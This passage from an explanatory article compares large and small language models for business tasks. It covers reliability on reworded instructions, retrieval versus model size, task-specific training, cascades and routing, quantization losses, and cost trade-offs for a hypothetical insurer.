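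The scores also depended heavily on the type of requirement. When the prompt asked for a reply entirely in capital letters, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 69.2% on individual prompts to 12.0% on the all-ten measure. The percentages fit 25 groups of ten prompts, which would mean the model passed 173 of 250 prompts but all ten in only three groups. The drop comes more from the stricter measure than from a sudden failure on reworded prompts. If the model had passed each prompt independently with a probability of 69.2%, it would have passed all ten in only 2.5% of groups. On requests for a title, the same model's score fell only from 98.4% to 89.2%. A user who needs replies in capital letters could not see this weakness from an overall average.

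Larger models generally did better among the 46 in the study, with exceptions. Qwen3 14B was less accurate than Qwen3 32B on the original prompts but scored higher on the all-ten measure. Dong and colleagues infer that high reliability doesn't require size beyond a certain point, though a single pair of models is weak evidence for that. More reasoning usually improved reliability, but it made Qwen3 32B less reliable.

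### Retrieval in place of stored facts

A model does not have to recall a fact from its parameters if the fact is in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. A company needs some such method for questions about its private files, because a public model of any size is unlikely to have been trained on them.

The benefit for public knowledge is harder to predict. Singh, Yu and colleagues (*To Memorize or to Retrieve*, 2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then tested them on nine sets of questions, with and without five passages from a searchable store of similar text. A store with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest improvement they observed. A model with 1 billion parameters would therefore need a store of about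 1 billion tokens, and a store many times larger would add little.

Most of the benefit did not require new information. In models with 728 million parameters or more, a store of the model's own training text gave 72% to 92% of the improvement that a store of unseen text gave. The training text evidently contained much useful material that these models could not recall without the store.

Whether small or large models gain more depends on the measure. The researchers fitted this formula for the reduction in loss on the correct answer:

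gain = C × N^−δ × (D/10N)^−ζ × log(1 + ηR)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store, all in billions. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each test. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, δ was 0.60. With equal training tokens per parameter, a model one-tenth the size therefore gained about four times as much (10^0.60). By this measure, small models gained more on seven of the nine tests.

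But on multiple-choice questions, retrieval generally raised accuracy more in larger models with more training. The two results are compatible because a retrieved passage can make several answers more likely at once. Suppose it raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 4% and of a wrong one from 2% to 6%. The loss on the right answer falls from 4.6 to 3.2, but the model still picks the wrong one. Since a lower loss may not change a small model's answers, a buyer should measure how many more questions it gets right with retrieval.

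The study's evidence that retrieval can replace size is indirect, because the researchers mainly compared retrieval with further training. Once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter, each token in the retrieval store replaced more than one token of additional training. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to search the store and process longer prompts. The model that indexed the text for searching had 8 billion parameters, more than any of the models that answered the questions. Better search queries helped on tests of knowledge but made little difference on other tests, so retrieval is a poor substitute for size when a task is difficult because of the reasoning it requires.

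### Further training for one job

A small model can also improve through training on the specific task. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on new variants of the IFEval prompts, using replies by Llama 3.3 70B that met the requirements. Qwen's score on the all-ten measure rose from 34.8% to more than 45% within about 200 training steps. Training on a general collection of instructions slightly lowered the score, so relevant examples evidently mattered more than additional training itself.

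The improved model was still well below Llama 3.3 70B's 71.0%. The gain could be smaller on unfamiliar requirements because the training prompts came from the same originals as the test, although the researchers removed exact duplicates.

Specializing a model can make it worse at other tasks. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 base models and found that those with more code in their training data tended to be better at programming, but once code exceeded about 20% to 25% of the data, they tended to do worse on several tests of ordinary language. A share of 15% to 25% seemed to be a reasonable compromise. These results concern pre-training, but further training on a narrow task can have a similar effect. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, lost accuracy on less familiar tests after ten passes over a set of mathematics problems. A buyer should test a specialized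 model on the requests it will receive outside its specialty, or make sure that it never receives any.

Further training also has a fixed cost. Suppose the insurer could spend $5,000 to make the medium model answer as well as the large one. It would then save $10 on calls per 1,000 questions, so it would recover the cost after 500,000 questions. The insurer would have to repeat at least some of the training whenever its policies changed, unless the model looked them up.

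### Checking answers and routing requests

A company can also use two sizes together. The simplest arrangement is a cascade, in which a larger model handles only the requests that a smaller one declines to answer. Suppose the insurer's medium model passes its 100 abstentions to the large one, which gets 50 right and 20 wrong and abstains on the other 30. The cascade costs $2 for the medium model's calls, $1.20 for the large model's and $60 for the remaining abstentions. The two models together give 80 wrong answers, so if each costs w dollars, the total is 63.20 + 80w dollars. That is $28.80 less than using the large model alone, whatever the value of w. It is also less than using the medium model alone if a wrong answer costs less than about $6.90. However, requests that go to both models take longer, and the cascade cannot correct wrong answers that the medium model gives instead of abstaining.

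A cascade works better if a program can check the first answer. Dong and colleagues let models try each prompt several times and counted the prompt as passed if any reply met the requirements. With three attempts, Qwen3 4B scored higher on the all-ten measure than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. At about 2N operations per token, three attempts by Qwen use less computation than one by Llama if Qwen's replies are less than about six times as long. Qwen reasoned before answering, so its replies could be longer than that. Llama would probably also have improved with three attempts. The method suits requirements that a program can check reliably, such as a word count, but few jobs have an equally reliable check on whether the content is true.

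Another option is to decide in advance which model should receive a request. This saves the first call, but someone has to predict which requests the small model will fail. A common measure of such predictions is the probability that a request the model passes gets a higher score than one it fails, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Dong and colleagues tried three methods with two models:

| Basis of the prediction | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
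|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| The model's perplexity on the prompt | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors | 0.757 | 0.759 |

Asking a model whether it can handle a request was therefore almost useless. The classifier did much better with only 400 training examples, but it still put about one pair in four in the wrong order. It also needs access to the model's internal vectors, which companies that sell models online seldom provide. For many buyers, the practical approach is to test which types of request the small model handles well, then route requests by type.

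### Compressing a larger model

Someone who runs a model on their own computer may be limited by memory. Quantization saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter but only about 2.3 at 2.6 bits. That is less than the 3 gigabytes a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs at 16 bits, so a quantized larger model can be an alternative to an unquantized smaller one.

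*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) measures how such compression affects a model's knowledge of 429 rare English words. The researchers asked 27 compressed models, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, to define each word and use it in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per parameter, some models became unusable. The other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of the definitions they had previously got right, while most with more than about 3 billion kept nearly all of theirs.

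After compression, the small models could usually still write sentences with the words. Before compression, Granite 4.0 H 1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards it denied that "dirge" was an English word, yet wrote a sentence about people who "take a dirge through Europe". A user who checks only for fluency could miss this kind of damage.

After compression, the larger model lost less in five of the six families with several sizes. Qwen2.5 7B lost 3.6% of its definitions, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 66.6%. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's loss fell between the two, so losses did not shrink steadily with size. These losses are relative to each model's own score before compression and cover only one kind of knowledge, so they do not establish that a heavily compressed large model beats an uncompressed small one on a given job.

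Milder compression is much safer. A common 4-bit format did no clear damage to definitions in any model with at least 1 billion parameters. Perplexity on ordinary text, which people often use to check compressed models, was a poor guide to the damage. It rose by similar amounts in two models, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of the definitions and the second lost 43.6%. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak also found that two compressed versions of the same model could behave differently, so a buyer should test the exact file that will run.

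### Comparing models from different makers

Size is a weaker guide when the models come from different developers. Many developers do not publish parameter counts, and most also keep secret how much computation they use for training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic made a partial disclosure in December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credited algorithmic improvements with much of the recent gain in capability.

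Even an exact figure for training computation would not be enough to work out a model's size. Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter per token (the 6ND rule). Ignoring post-training, 10²⁶ operations could therefore train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion parameters on 83 trillion tokens.

Pre-training loss is not a sufficient guide either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about equal pre-training losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI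 has not published these models' sizes, so the figures do not isolate the effect of parameter count.

To measure how much information size leaves out, Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict a base model's test scores, first from its parameter count and number of training tokens, then with details of its data and design added. The table shows the average error of each prediction method in percentage points, along with the error from always guessing the median score.

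| Test | Median score | Size and tokens | With data and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |

Knowing a model's size and number of training tokens removed about two thirds of the error in predicting its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but less than a third on HumanEval, a test of programming. Adding other details about the model cut the remaining error by 3% to 28%, depending on the test. Most of the useful details concerned the training data. For example, models that tended to generate text like web pages did worse on TruthfulQA. Design choices unrelated to size, such as how the model represents the position of each token, made only a small difference.

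These are correlations among models released between 2019 and 2024. Few of the models had more than 50 billion parameters, and none were mixture-of-experts or post-trained models. The researchers trained several 460-million-parameter models to check the findings on code and web text, and the results mostly agreed. But developers seldom publish enough about their data for a buyer to use such a formula.

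Models of the same size can also differ because of post-training. In Dong and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.1% on the all-ten measure and Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0%. That gap is more than twice the 6.3 points between Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. A model's recent scores on similar tasks are therefore more useful for making a shortlist than its parameter count.

### When to choose the largest affordable model

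The largest affordable model is a sensible default when requests are broad, rare or unpredictable. A company's general assistant may have to explain a tax rule, repair a spreadsheet and translate a letter. Nobody can set a minimum standard or train a specialist model for every such task. Larger models also tend to know more obscure facts and have more of the uncommon skills that small models never learn. Retrieval helps less here because nobody knows in advance which documents to store.

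Low volume can also be a reason to skip a careful test. In the insurer's example, the large model's calls cost $10 more per 1,000 questions than the medium model's. An office that asks 1,000 questions a month would save $120 a year on calls by choosing the medium model, probably less than the test would cost.

The buyer has to weigh errors and delay as well as the price of calls. If wrong answers are expensive and nobody checks them, the buyer should at least test how often the model guesses when it should abstain. The buyer can also revisit the choice after a few months, using a record of real requests to test which kinds of work smaller models could take over.
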